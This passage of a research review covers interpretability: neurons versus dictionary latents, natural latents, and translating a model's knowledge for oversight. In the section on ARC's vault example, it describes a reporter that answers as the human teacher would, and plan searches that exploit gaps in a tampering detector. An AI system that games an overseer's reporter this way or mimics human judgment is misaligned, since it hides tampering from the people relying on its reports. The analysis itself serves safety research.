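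What counts as one thing is the main issue for granularity. Cammarata doubts that much in interpretability depends on it and cares more about why things share a neuron, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether networks are too tangled to understand. But "the Titanic" and "sea voyages of that period" are concepts at different levels of detail, and the activation threshold determines which of them the neuron appears to represent. The network fixes the order of inputs from strongest to weakest activation, but it doesn't fix a cutoff where the concept ends.

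Such a cutoff might come from what the network uses. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of expert activations on each pass through the model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This supports giving strong activations more weight when deciding what a neuron represents. But an average loss can hide damage to rare abilities, and the permitted increase in loss is another threshold that someone has to choose.

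Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations into modes by their role in the computation, based on which earlier units made the neuron fire and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had several, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

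Grouping by computation is better than grouping by topic because it can reveal that the network treats two very different texts in the same way. But it still requires deciding how similar two cases must be to count as one mode. *DUNE* (2026) groups the images that activate each unit of the vision model DINOv2, using a clustering algorithm that makes this decision separately for each unit. It finds one group for some units and as many as eight for others. If modes or groups are the real units of meaning, the list of neurons is not the list of concepts, and the number of concepts again depends on the method used.

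The analysis of modes also includes random-direction baselines. These matter because Heap and colleagues found that even latents from random networks can get good explanation scores. The baselines can show that neurons are better than arbitrary directions, but not that they are better than the directions a dictionary would learn.

The last test was whether a short description could predict a neuron's behaviour. Given a description written by an AI agent, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is fairly easy, since the general topic is often enough to rule out a random passage. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions therefore capture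 much, but not all, of what a neuron does when it fires strongly.

### Neurons judged by their output

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts might still make the same contribution each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written during a fellowship at Anthropic, therefore examines what neurons add to the residual stream. It interprets the added vector with the J-lens, a method that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words. The J-lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

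As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains, the method nudges the residual stream at one layer and records how the final layer moves. Averaging the response over many texts gives a matrix J. For a neuron with output vector w, the effect on each possible next token is then approximately

U J w

where U is the matrix that converts the final layer's state into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores suggest what the neuron contributes. The method is probably less suited to concepts that no single token names.

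One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to two very different questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron has one function if we classify it by its output, but at least two if we classify it by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

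This result considerably weakens the old objection, but it also changes what a neuron's concept is. "The answer is John" is a coherent contribution to predicting text, yet few people would put an evangelist and a piece of software in the same category. The neuron's concept is coarse when judged by meaning but very fine when judged by wording, so a researcher has to decide which of these to describe before asking how specific the neuron is.

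Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Without this consistency, each layer would need its own vocabulary. But they found no one-to-one match between neurons and facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to that fact.

### Concepts spread over several neurons

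Multi-step reasoning, like facts, can involve groups of neurons. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as the move from city to state, and altering those sets changed the answer. If the network uses a state by activating a small set of neurons together, that set is arguably its concept of the state. The architecture determines the individual neurons but not how to group them, so a method for grouping them needs its own rule for how finely to divide them. Neurons are also an incomplete list of a transformer's parts because they leave out whatever attention contributes.

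Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them to detect it. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers had the advantage of labels, so this result doesn't show that the neurons are poor units. But, like the earlier evidence, it suggests that a category people care about may not correspond to a few neurons, even when the network has the information needed to recognise it.

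The number of neurons involved in a single prediction is a further difficulty. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the 2.9 percent limit on added loss to 23 open models. In every family of dense models, those without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
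|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token, while the dictionaries described earlier mostly use between a few dozen and a few hundred latents. The comparison is not quite fair, because replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstruction also harms predictions, often by more than 2.9 percent. But a complete account of even one token in terms of neurons would be very long, and it could be hard to understand even if each neuron had a clear meaning.

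The same reply gives reasons to doubt how general Goodfire's sparsity result is. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but they also kept all the neurons in another expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule, or 12 percent if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet been run on the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends much less on which token is being processed.

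### The choice of texts

Even a fixed unit can be described differently depending on the data used to study it. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that explanations of neurons should be tested on unfamiliar material, including patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and attempts to bypass safeguards. A neuron that does one thing in ordinary text might do another in this material, and safety researchers most need explanations to hold when a model behaves unexpectedly.

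The choice of texts also affects how specific a neuron seems. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a paper on models of computer code, divides any reading of a neuron into the inputs shown and the rule that turns activations into a statement about the neuron. It proposes comparing inputs where a construct plays its role with ordinary code and with inputs where the same token appears outside that role. Suppose a neuron fires on the word "for" in loops. If the test programs use "for" only in loops, nobody can tell whether the neuron represents loops or just the word. Adding comments that contain "for" could distinguish the two. Researchers with different test sets would therefore assign the same neuron concepts of different breadth.

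This complicates the older finding that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with much weaker description tools, so better descriptions of neurons in newer models don't show that neurons have overtaken latents. According to Africa, Cammarata found that sparse autoencoders mostly recovered copies of existing neurons, which would make latents and neurons more alike than the earlier ratings implied. A direct test would take neurons and latents from the same MLP layer of a recent model, describe both with the same tools, and check the descriptions on the same unfamiliar texts. It should also score weak activations, since strong activations could be clean while weak ones contain overlapping information.

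## Whether a network has a determinate ontology

A network's ontology is the set of concepts in which it represents the world. The ontology is determinate if there is a fact about which concepts those are that doesn't depend on who studies the network or what tools they use. Dictionaries change with their size, seed and training loss, and even a fixed neuron can look broad or narrow depending on which texts researchers show it. Concluding from this that networks have no determinate ontology would conflate three questions.

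### Three separate questions

Whether a network has a determinate ontology involves three questions. The first is whether there is any fact about which concepts the network uses. The second is whether that fact includes a single level of detail, since there could be a fact that the network uses both "animal" and "dog". The third is whether present methods can find the answer. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, for example, two common autoencoder designs missed nearly all of the true directions. Such failures leave the first two questions open. A method that returned the same list of concepts every time wouldn't answer them either, because the agreement could come from the method.

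*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that researchers call features, including single neurons, linear directions and the components of a circuit, and attributes the variation to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Two researchers could agree on every measurement of a network and still count different numbers of features in it.

A network's ontology could be determinate without being accurate, because there could be a fact about which concepts the network uses even if some of them correspond to nothing outside it. On accuracy, *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) asks whether networks uncover the true factors behind their data or construct features that happen to be useful, and suggests that networks with different architectures should converge if they discover real patterns.

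Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. On their view, it is therefore well defined how faithfully an explanation fits a model, but a network could still contain explanations at more than one level.

### A fixed list of features

The simplest view is that a finite list of true features exists and the tools fail to find it. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture is an early, related idea, and Peng and colleagues' theory of atoms is a more precise version. The best argument for this view is that the sparsity objective would distort the list even if one existed, so we should expect dictionaries to disagree. Most of the directions Peng and colleagues traced also persisted as dictionaries grew.

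If this view is right, researchers who vary a dictionary's size and settings should eventually reach a point where it settles on the true list, perhaps with a visible change in the scaling curves. Lewis Smith, who has worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, made this point in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) and the discussion below it. At the time, Smith knew of no evidence that dictionaries settle in this way, even in toy models. The persistent directions are a step towards such evidence, but they don't show that the list is finite.

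Smith also doubts that there is a list of simple concepts in the world for a network to learn. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is a compound of the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". This objection is weaker than it seems, because a network could have a definite list of directions even if none of them matched a concept that people find simple.

### Several vocabularies in one layer

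On another view, a network can use several levels of detail at once, all equally real. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes an imaginary language model that represents 1,000 animals as directions in a 50-dimensional space. The model also uses this space to represent 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length. Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants, while others read the attributes, such as to work out that a furry animal may be a problem for someone with allergies.

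An activation vector x in this space then has two complete descriptions:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₀₀₀v₁₀₀₀

x = b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + b₅₀w₅₀

The v's are animal directions and the w's are attribute directions. Each sum already equals x, so a dictionary that used both would produce 2x. Halving every coefficient corrects the total but gives the wrong activations. A circuit that reads "elephant" would seem to get half its input from the elephant entry and half from 50 attributes.

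Using only one of the vocabularies makes the circuits that use the other hard to follow. A circuit that reads "size" has 1,000 small connections if the animals are the units, and a circuit that stores a fact about elephants has 50 if the attributes are. Bushnaq concludes that the model's ontology doesn't correspond to any single basis, even though every feature in the example is an ordinary direction. No dictionary can have all 1,050 of the model's own variables as its activations, so a better dictionary wouldn't solve the problem.

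One reader objected that the attributes are the real units, because only they can vary freely. In this model an elephant is just its attributes, so the model can't tell an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq replied that some directions in the space have their own circuits, which would be hard to recognise from a description of the network in terms of attributes alone. Bushnaq guesses that such cases are common, because there is little reason for separate circuits to use the same units. The two disagree over whether a unit is something that can vary independently or something that later computation uses.

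### Continuous representations

Some representations may have no units, as when a network represents years as points along a curve. Work by Engels and colleagues and by Michaud and colleagues makes this a serious possibility for parts of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a concept people can understand, which includes shapes like this curve.

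A continuous representation can still be determinate. If a network represents years as positions along a curve, there may be a definite fact about the curve's shape and about which later layers respond to position along it, but none about how many year concepts it contains. Similarly, a compass can have 4, 8 or 32 named points, and the choice of number doesn't change the directions themselves. This argument applies only where the network represents something that varies continuously. Whether a token is a comma isn't a matter of degree, so the argument probably covers at most part of a network's ontology.

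### Units chosen for a task

Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, which is compatible with any view of what networks contain. A stronger claim is that units exist only relative to a purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that causal abstraction, a mathematical framework for relating simple descriptions of a network to detailed ones, allows different levels of description to serve different explanatory goals. For example, blocking every request about weapons requires a broad concept, while tracing a single factual error may require a very narrow one.

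But a description can be useful without matching how the network works. We can predict what a calculator will display by assuming that it represents numbers and adds them, however its circuits are laid out. Smith uses this example, which comes from Daniel Dennett's idea that we can often predict a system by treating it as if it had certain representations. So the success of some units at a task doesn't show that they are the network's own. The network could also have its own units even if different tasks need different ones, because a network with both broad and narrow concepts would produce the same result.

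### Computation without features

Smith goes further and questions whether features account for most of what a network does. The argument is aimed at the strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that everything the network represents is a direction, combined with the claim that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole computation. Smith suspects that few researchers would defend this outright, but argues that proposals to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one depend on it.

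The main argument against a network having a determinate ontology relies on Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if one of its parts stands for it, as a spreadsheet cell stands for a price, and tacitly if it behaves in the right way without having such a part. A chess player who consults a mental picture of the board to find legal moves still has to find the legal moves on that picture. At some stage the player must apply the rules without looking anything up, or the explanation never ends. A network's knowledge of how knights move could likewise lie in a collection of circuits, with no feature for the rule.

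AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is a clearer case. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. It might choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave better results. Some judgements about the position may be readable from the network, and some variable must record the decision, but the reason for the decision may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, so the example shows only that tacit computation is possible.

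Explicit variables can also be hard to interpret. A counter for how many times an internal procedure has run would have a clear function, but it wouldn't correspond to anything in the input or output. Researchers who interpret latents by reading the texts that activate them would probably not work out what it counts.

The chess argument shows that some knowledge must be tacit, but not how much. A defender of features could say that the rule for knights is in the network's weights while the position of the knight is a feature in its activations. Every program has this division between instructions and data, and a complete list of the data is still possible. Smith would reply that such a list leaves out most of what we want to know. Finding a feature for Arabic doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic, which might depend on the alphabet alone or on grammar as well.

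In a later review of the post, Smith was more confident and thought the title should have said that the hypothesis "is wrong". Saying that a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it doesn't explain how the feature comes to mean that concept. Smith considered a weaker version more defensible, but was sceptical of that too. In this version, directions are the network's main internal format but need not make sense to people. It is hard to test, because a researcher can loosen the definition of a feature whenever a counterexample appears.

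If a network has a concept only tacitly, there may be no fact about how finely it divides that concept. Smith gives the example of bacteria, which act as though they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, but through many separate behaviours. Nothing inside a bacterium determines whether its goal is to find food, to survive or to reproduce.

### What later computation reads

These views disagree partly over what makes a concept the network's own. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes a feature as a match between something inside a network and a condition outside it, where the network uses that match in a task. A probe can show that the match exists, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention. This suggests choosing between rival descriptions by counting a concept as the network's own if later computation uses it as a unit.

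In an invented language model, one layer gives every punctuation mark a shared direction, p, plus a direction of its own: c for commas, f for full stops and q for question marks. All the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. Two later neurons take input from this layer. The word-break neuron computes p·x, the extent of the activation vector x along p, and makes the next token less likely to continue the previous word. The lower-case neuron computes c·x and makes a capital letter less likely.

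| Input | Activation vector | Word-break neuron | Lower-case neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | p + c | 1 | 1 |
| Full stop | p + f | 1 | 0 |
| Question mark | p + q | 1 | 0 |
| Comma with p removed | c | 0 | 1 |
| Comma with c removed | p | 1 | 0 |

The concepts "punctuation" and "comma" both pass this test. Removing p from a comma switches off the word-break neuron and leaves the lower-case neuron unchanged, and removing p from full stops and question marks also switches off the word-break neuron. Removing c from a comma switches off the lower-case neuron and leaves the word-break neuron unchanged. The network does in fact use both concepts, and neither is more a part of its ontology than the other.

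A concept can also fail the test. Suppose that in another network with the same activation vectors, the word-break neuron computes c·x + f·x + q·x. It gives the same output for all three marks, but removing p now has no effect. "Punctuation" exists in this network only as a list in one neuron's weights, and that list would not include an exclamation mark with its own direction. As in the labrador example, a dictionary trained on this layer could not be used to distinguish the two networks, and absorption would tend to keep its general punctuation latent from activating on commas. The first network therefore has a definite ontology with two levels, and a standard method would misdescribe it.

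Applied widely enough, the test could help decide between the views. If circuits throughout a layer read the same set of directions, that would favour a fixed list. If neighbouring circuits read overlapping sets, as in the animal example, that would favour several vocabularies. If circuits respond smoothly to position along a curve, that would favour a continuous representation. If researchers could disrupt a behaviour only by damaging many parts together, with no part carrying the concept, the knowledge might be tacit. Bushnaq proposes first breaking the network's weights into simple circuits, then looking at which directions each circuit reads and writes.

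The test still depends on what counts as one reader. Smith studied circuits that handle relative clauses in small Pythia models and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. On the texts that activated them most strongly, many of these latents seemed to have a more specific role. A representation may therefore be broad for one circuit and narrow for another. If so, we can't say how broad it is without specifying which circuit reads it.

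### Natural latents

The main argument for determinacy is that if the world itself divides in certain ways, different minds that predict it well may be forced towards the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with an unobserved, or latent, variable (unrelated to the latents of an autoencoder). The agents could agree on every prediction and still use very different variables, a kind of indeterminacy that Wentworth and Lorell associate with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

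A variable L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

Redundancy: L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once we know L, neither observation tells us anything more about the other, so L includes everything the two have in common. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out L, so L includes only what they have in common.

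The central theorem is that any variable M that satisfies mediation determines any variable R that satisfies redundancy:

R = g(M), for some function g

This is because X₁ and X₂ both contain R, and M accounts for everything they share. If Alice's variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Alice's is a function of Bob's. If both are natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

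Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the redundancy condition is necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. In that case, Alice's variable is a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

Their worked example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, since the two batches are independent once we know it. The majority result nearly satisfies redundancy, because both batches will usually have the same winner. After seeing one batch, the average remaining uncertainty about the other's majority is 0.058 bits.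 It comes almost entirely from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up some 6 percent of the possibilities and leave close to one bit of doubt each. For approximate cases, the theorem becomes

H(R | M) ≤ (mediation error) + 2 × (redundancy error)

where H(R | M) is the uncertainty about R that remains once we know M. Here the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so the bias almost determines the majority.

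The coin also shows how the two conditions limit the level of detail. The majority is too coarse to be a natural latent. It fails mediation because, by a rough calculation, the two batches share nearly 4 bits of information and the majority accounts for just under one. The bias to ten decimal places is too fine. It fails redundancy because 1,000 flips reveal the bias only to within about 0.03. With a finite number of flips, however, the conditions hold only approximately, and someone has to decide how much error to accept.

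### One level or one at each level

The theorem limits the level of detail only if the agents agree on how to divide the world into observations. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume this agreement, and a different division can give a different natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion, uses large random groups of dogs as the observations, because a single dog might have three legs and be unrepresentative. The natural latent is then the set of general facts about dogs. If the observations were parts of one dog, the latent would include facts about that dog, such as the colour of its fur.

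In the discussion of that post, a reader applied the idea to trees. No variable can satisfy both conditions for individual trees of every kind. Two firs aren't independent given only what all trees share, because firs have other things in common that acacias lack, and a variable that included those things couldn't be worked out from an acacia. But "fir" is a natural latent over individual firs, and "tree" is one over the kinds of tree. The same reasoning extends to plants and living things. On this account, each level has one natural latent, which fits the view that "animal" and "dog" are equally real.

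There may also be far too many levels. Adragna, another commenter, pointed out that a collection of dogs has a huge number of subsets, each with its own shared properties. Grey dogs with three legs, for example, would have their own natural latent. No system could learn all of these, so the theory needs a separate rule for which ones a network will learn.

Sam Eisenstat's newer theory, condensation, deals with many variables at once. As *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* explains, it scores a model on every subset S of the observations. The score is the total entropy, or information content, of the variables that contribute to S, each measured given the variables above it. This total can't be lower than the entropy of S, and a model is perfect if the two are equal for every subset. A single variable that encoded the whole dataset would do badly, because it would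 add its full entropy to the score of even one observation.

The summary's example has 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. The model that scores well has one variable for the centre of each cluster and each group, so the right answer includes both levels. If two models are perfect, each concept in one, together with the concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other. Agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. Perfect models are rare, though, because a single observation would have to reveal every variable above it exactly. In imperfect models, information can leak between neighbouring concepts.

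Natural latents have a similar weakness when two agents make approximately the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, which is small compared with a million. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, and the second agent's is empty. Commenters replied that these agents have different beliefs, so perhaps their concepts ought to differ. A later addition to the post proves that one way of constructing the latents keeps them closer, but the guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows.

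Even where the theorem applies exactly, it constrains what information Bob's variable contains, not how that information is divided into units. Alice's variable is some function of Bob's, but that function could be extremely complicated. For example, if Bob's variable is the record of 1,000 coin flips, anyone can estimate the coin's bias from it, but Bob has no separate concept of bias. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a real system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to keep only the natural latent, because that is the smallest summary that loses nothing relevant. Whether a particular network has done this depends on what its later layers read.

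## What this means for translating a model's knowledge into human concepts

Even if a network has a definite set of concepts, few of them may match ours. To get answers from it, we have to connect its concepts to human ones. In the vault example from ARC's 2021 report, this means building a direct translator, which uses the predictor's internal state to report whether the diamond is still there, rather than a human simulator, which answers as someone watching the footage would.

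ARC considers this problem closely related to ontology identification, which means finding the parts of a model's representation that correspond to things people have words for. This can be possible even when the model's ontology differs from ours. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the predictor tracks the contents of every point in space, and a search through those points can still locate the diamond. But their example specifies the predictor's variables. In a real network, someone has to find them first, and dictionaries of different sizes give different lists of variables.

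### Linking latents to a human concept

Suppose researchers build a reporter by linking the concept "someone has tampered with the camera" to latents in a dictionary. A large dictionary might have no general latent for tampering, only separate latents for specific kinds, such as a covered lens, a looped recording or a cut cable. The reporter then needs a rule such as "report tampering if any latent on this list is active", and it will miss every kind of tampering whose latent is not on the list. Such lists can be long. One of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries had more than a hundred latents for the word "the".

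If the dictionary does have a general latent, absorption can leave unnoticed exceptions. The latent might not fire on looped recordings because a narrower latent covers them, just as the latent for words starting with S did not fire on "short".

Some kinds of tampering may be too rare to have a latent. In Claude 3 Sonnet, rarer concepts were less likely to have one, though broader latents could have carried some of the information. Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on different data share the features that are common in both datasets. Training the dictionary on more examples of tampering might therefore help, but only with the kinds someone thought to include. Their other main result is that sufficiently large dictionaries recover broad features as well as narrow ones. If this also holds for language models, it would ease the problems of long lists and absorption.

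Finally, several translations may fit equally well. Two training runs can produce different latents, and researchers could build a reporter from each that answers correctly on every case they check. The two reporters might still give different answers about a kind of tampering that nobody checked, and researchers would have no reason, based on the training data, to trust one over the other.

### Average and worst-case coverage

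These gaps matter more for some purposes than for others. As an illustration, suppose that tampering divides into 40 equally common kinds, and that the researchers identify each one correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. On average the reporter covers 95 percent of tampering. The chance that it misses no kind at all is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

so there is an 87 percent chance that at least one kind goes unreported. To have a 95 percent chance of missing none, the researchers would need to identify each kind with a probability of about 0.9987.

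The result depends heavily on how finely the dictionary divides the concept:

| Kinds of tampering | Average coverage | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 40 | 95% | 13% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% |

A larger dictionary could therefore make a complete translation less likely, unless each link also becomes more reliable. The figures in the table also depend on the misses being independent. If they tend to happen together, for example because one mistake affects many latents, the chance of missing none is higher than the table shows.

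Average coverage is a reasonable measure for estimating how often tampering happens, but a poor one when a system searches many plans for one that the reporter approves. If the reporter misses looped recordings, a plan that loops the recording and loses the diamond looks as good as a plan that protects the diamond. The search can then favour the plans on which the reporter is wrong.

This is one reason to aim for a method that works in the worst case, as ARC does by rejecting any proposal for which someone can think of a counterexample. In a review of ARC's report, a participant in ARC's contest for solutions called this strange and preferred to rank proposals by how likely they are to reduce the risk. That seems right for choosing between imperfect methods, but the ranking should still account for whether something will search for the gaps in those methods.

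### Interpretations that make the teacher right

A reporter can also go wrong by translating the network in an unintended way. In logic, an interpretation maps each word of a language to something in a given domain, and a sentence is true under it if the sentence holds for those things. Here the domain is the predictor, and the intended interpretation maps "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds. A scrambled interpretation might map "diamond" to the representation of eggs.

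If the only feedback is a human teacher's answers, training rewards any interpretation that makes those answers true. When the footage misleads the teacher, a scrambled interpretation that makes the wrong answer true scores better than the intended one. Speakers of a foreign language can correct someone learning it, but this training includes no such correction from the predictor.

A teacher's labels can fit many different rules for translating latents into a human concept. Three latents that are each on or off have eight possible patterns. If the teacher labels five of these "diamond present" or "diamond absent", 2³ = 8 rules fit all the labels, because each of the other three patterns could go either way. With a fourth latent there are 16 patterns, and five labels leave 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules. More labels, or a preference for simple rules, would narrow the choice. But if tampering occurs only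 in the unlabelled patterns, the teacher can't tell from the labels which rule is right.

In an extreme case, the reporter first predicts what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes it true. It would give the same answers as a human simulator while technically translating that state. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. But the theorem allows any domain, whereas a reporter has to interpret one particular network. The theorem shows that truth under some interpretation is easy to achieve in general, but it doesn't show that training would find such an interpretation.

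Interventions could rule out many scrambled interpretations. If a direction means "the diamond is in the vault", removing it should affect the predictor's later computation the way a missing diamond would. A direction that represents eggs should fail this test. The test checks one proposed link at a time, so researchers can run it without a canonical dictionary, although more than one interpretation might pass.

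Another proposal is for interpretability researchers to analyse parts of the predictor and train the reporter to reproduce their conclusions, perhaps following the predictor through training to see when each concept first appears. This would push the reporter to use the network's structure, but the reporter would also learn the researchers' systematic mistakes. For example, if they assumed that an absorbed latent fires on every instance of the concept it appears to represent, the reporter would learn the same error.

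### Extending a concept beyond the easy cases

A related debate is about whether automated ontology identification is possible, that is, whether an algorithm could find the right translation automatically. Such an algorithm would take a predictor and a finite set of cases that people can judge, and return a reporter. The reporter would be guaranteed never to output "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to correctly output "yes" in at least some cases beyond the range of the original set.

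The argument against it starts by adding the reporter's new answers to the labelled cases and running the algorithm again. If both guarantees hold every time, each round extends the concept a little without mistakes. Repeating this seems to settle even very unfamiliar cases from answers about ordinary ones alone. But the right answer in an unfamiliar case can depend on what people value, and it is unclear how the original labels could have contained that information.

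Suppose a robot surgeon could turn a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because its mirrored molecules would be incompatible with food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of this might ask only whether the dog was healthy. Moving or rotating the dog would do it no harm, and mirroring a diamond wouldn't bother its owner. To distinguish the changes that matter from those that don't, an algorithm needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds.

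One objection is that endless progress need not reach every case. A text classifier could forever learn to handle documents with one more trailing space each round, without ever improving on harder documents. Another objection is that repetition can't extract more information than the labels contain. Proponents reply that the rounds could be steps in one long inference, so the question is how much information the labels contain.

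A 99 percent guarantee would also be more realistic than certainty, but errors would accumulate. If each round independently has a 99 percent chance of adding only correct answers, the chance that 100 rounds contain no error is about 37 percent. Combining several reporters helps only if they don't make the same mistakes. The proponents tried to prove that automated ontology identification is impossible, but did not produce a formal proof.

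Perhaps the most useful objection is that a reporter could leave strange cases undecided, and a planner could keep to plans under which the diamond is clearly safe. But the reporter would have to recognise that a case is strange, which the owner in the dog example could not do. Even a canonical list of the network's concepts would not be enough, because the predictor in that example might represent the mirrored molecules perfectly and people would still have to decide whether "healthy" covers a dog that can't eat.

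### Readouts without an inventory

The main reply to all these worries is that answering a question requires a reliable readout, not a complete and unique list of concepts. A linear probe, for example, computes a score directly from the activation vector x:

score = w·x + b

where w is a learned direction and b is a constant. In Bushnaq's imaginary model with 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, one probe could read "elephant" and another "furry" without anyone deciding which vocabulary is the model's own.

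The same score can be written in terms of a dictionary. If e is the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, then

w·x = w·c + z₁(w·D₁) + … + zₘ(w·Dₘ) + w·e

A rule that uses only a few latents drops most of these terms, and even a rule that uses every latent cannot use w·e directly. A probe should therefore have an advantage when labels are available, unless the restriction to latents helps avoid misleading patterns in the training data.

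*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that restriction helps on 113 datasets, including under conditions that might favour latents, such as few training examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

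*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a clearer disadvantage in detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of requests. A single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probes on unfamiliar requests. Probes trained on the dictionary's reconstruction also did worse there, which suggests that the dictionary had discarded relevant information (the w·e term above).

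These results support using probes when people know the question in advance and can label examples. They provide less evidence about whether dictionaries can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. The argument about interpretations also applies to probes. A probe trained only on cases where the footage is trustworthy might learn what the footage shows instead of where the diamond is, because the two always agree in its training data.

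### Explanations in ordinary language

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, propose a readout that needs neither a dictionary nor a list of questions. Their system rebuilds an activation vector from a written description of it, using two language models. The activation verbaliser receives the vector in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation. The activation reconstructor sees only that text and tries to recover the vector. In outline,

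h → explanation → ĥ

where h is the original activation vector and ĥ the reconstruction. Training aims to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

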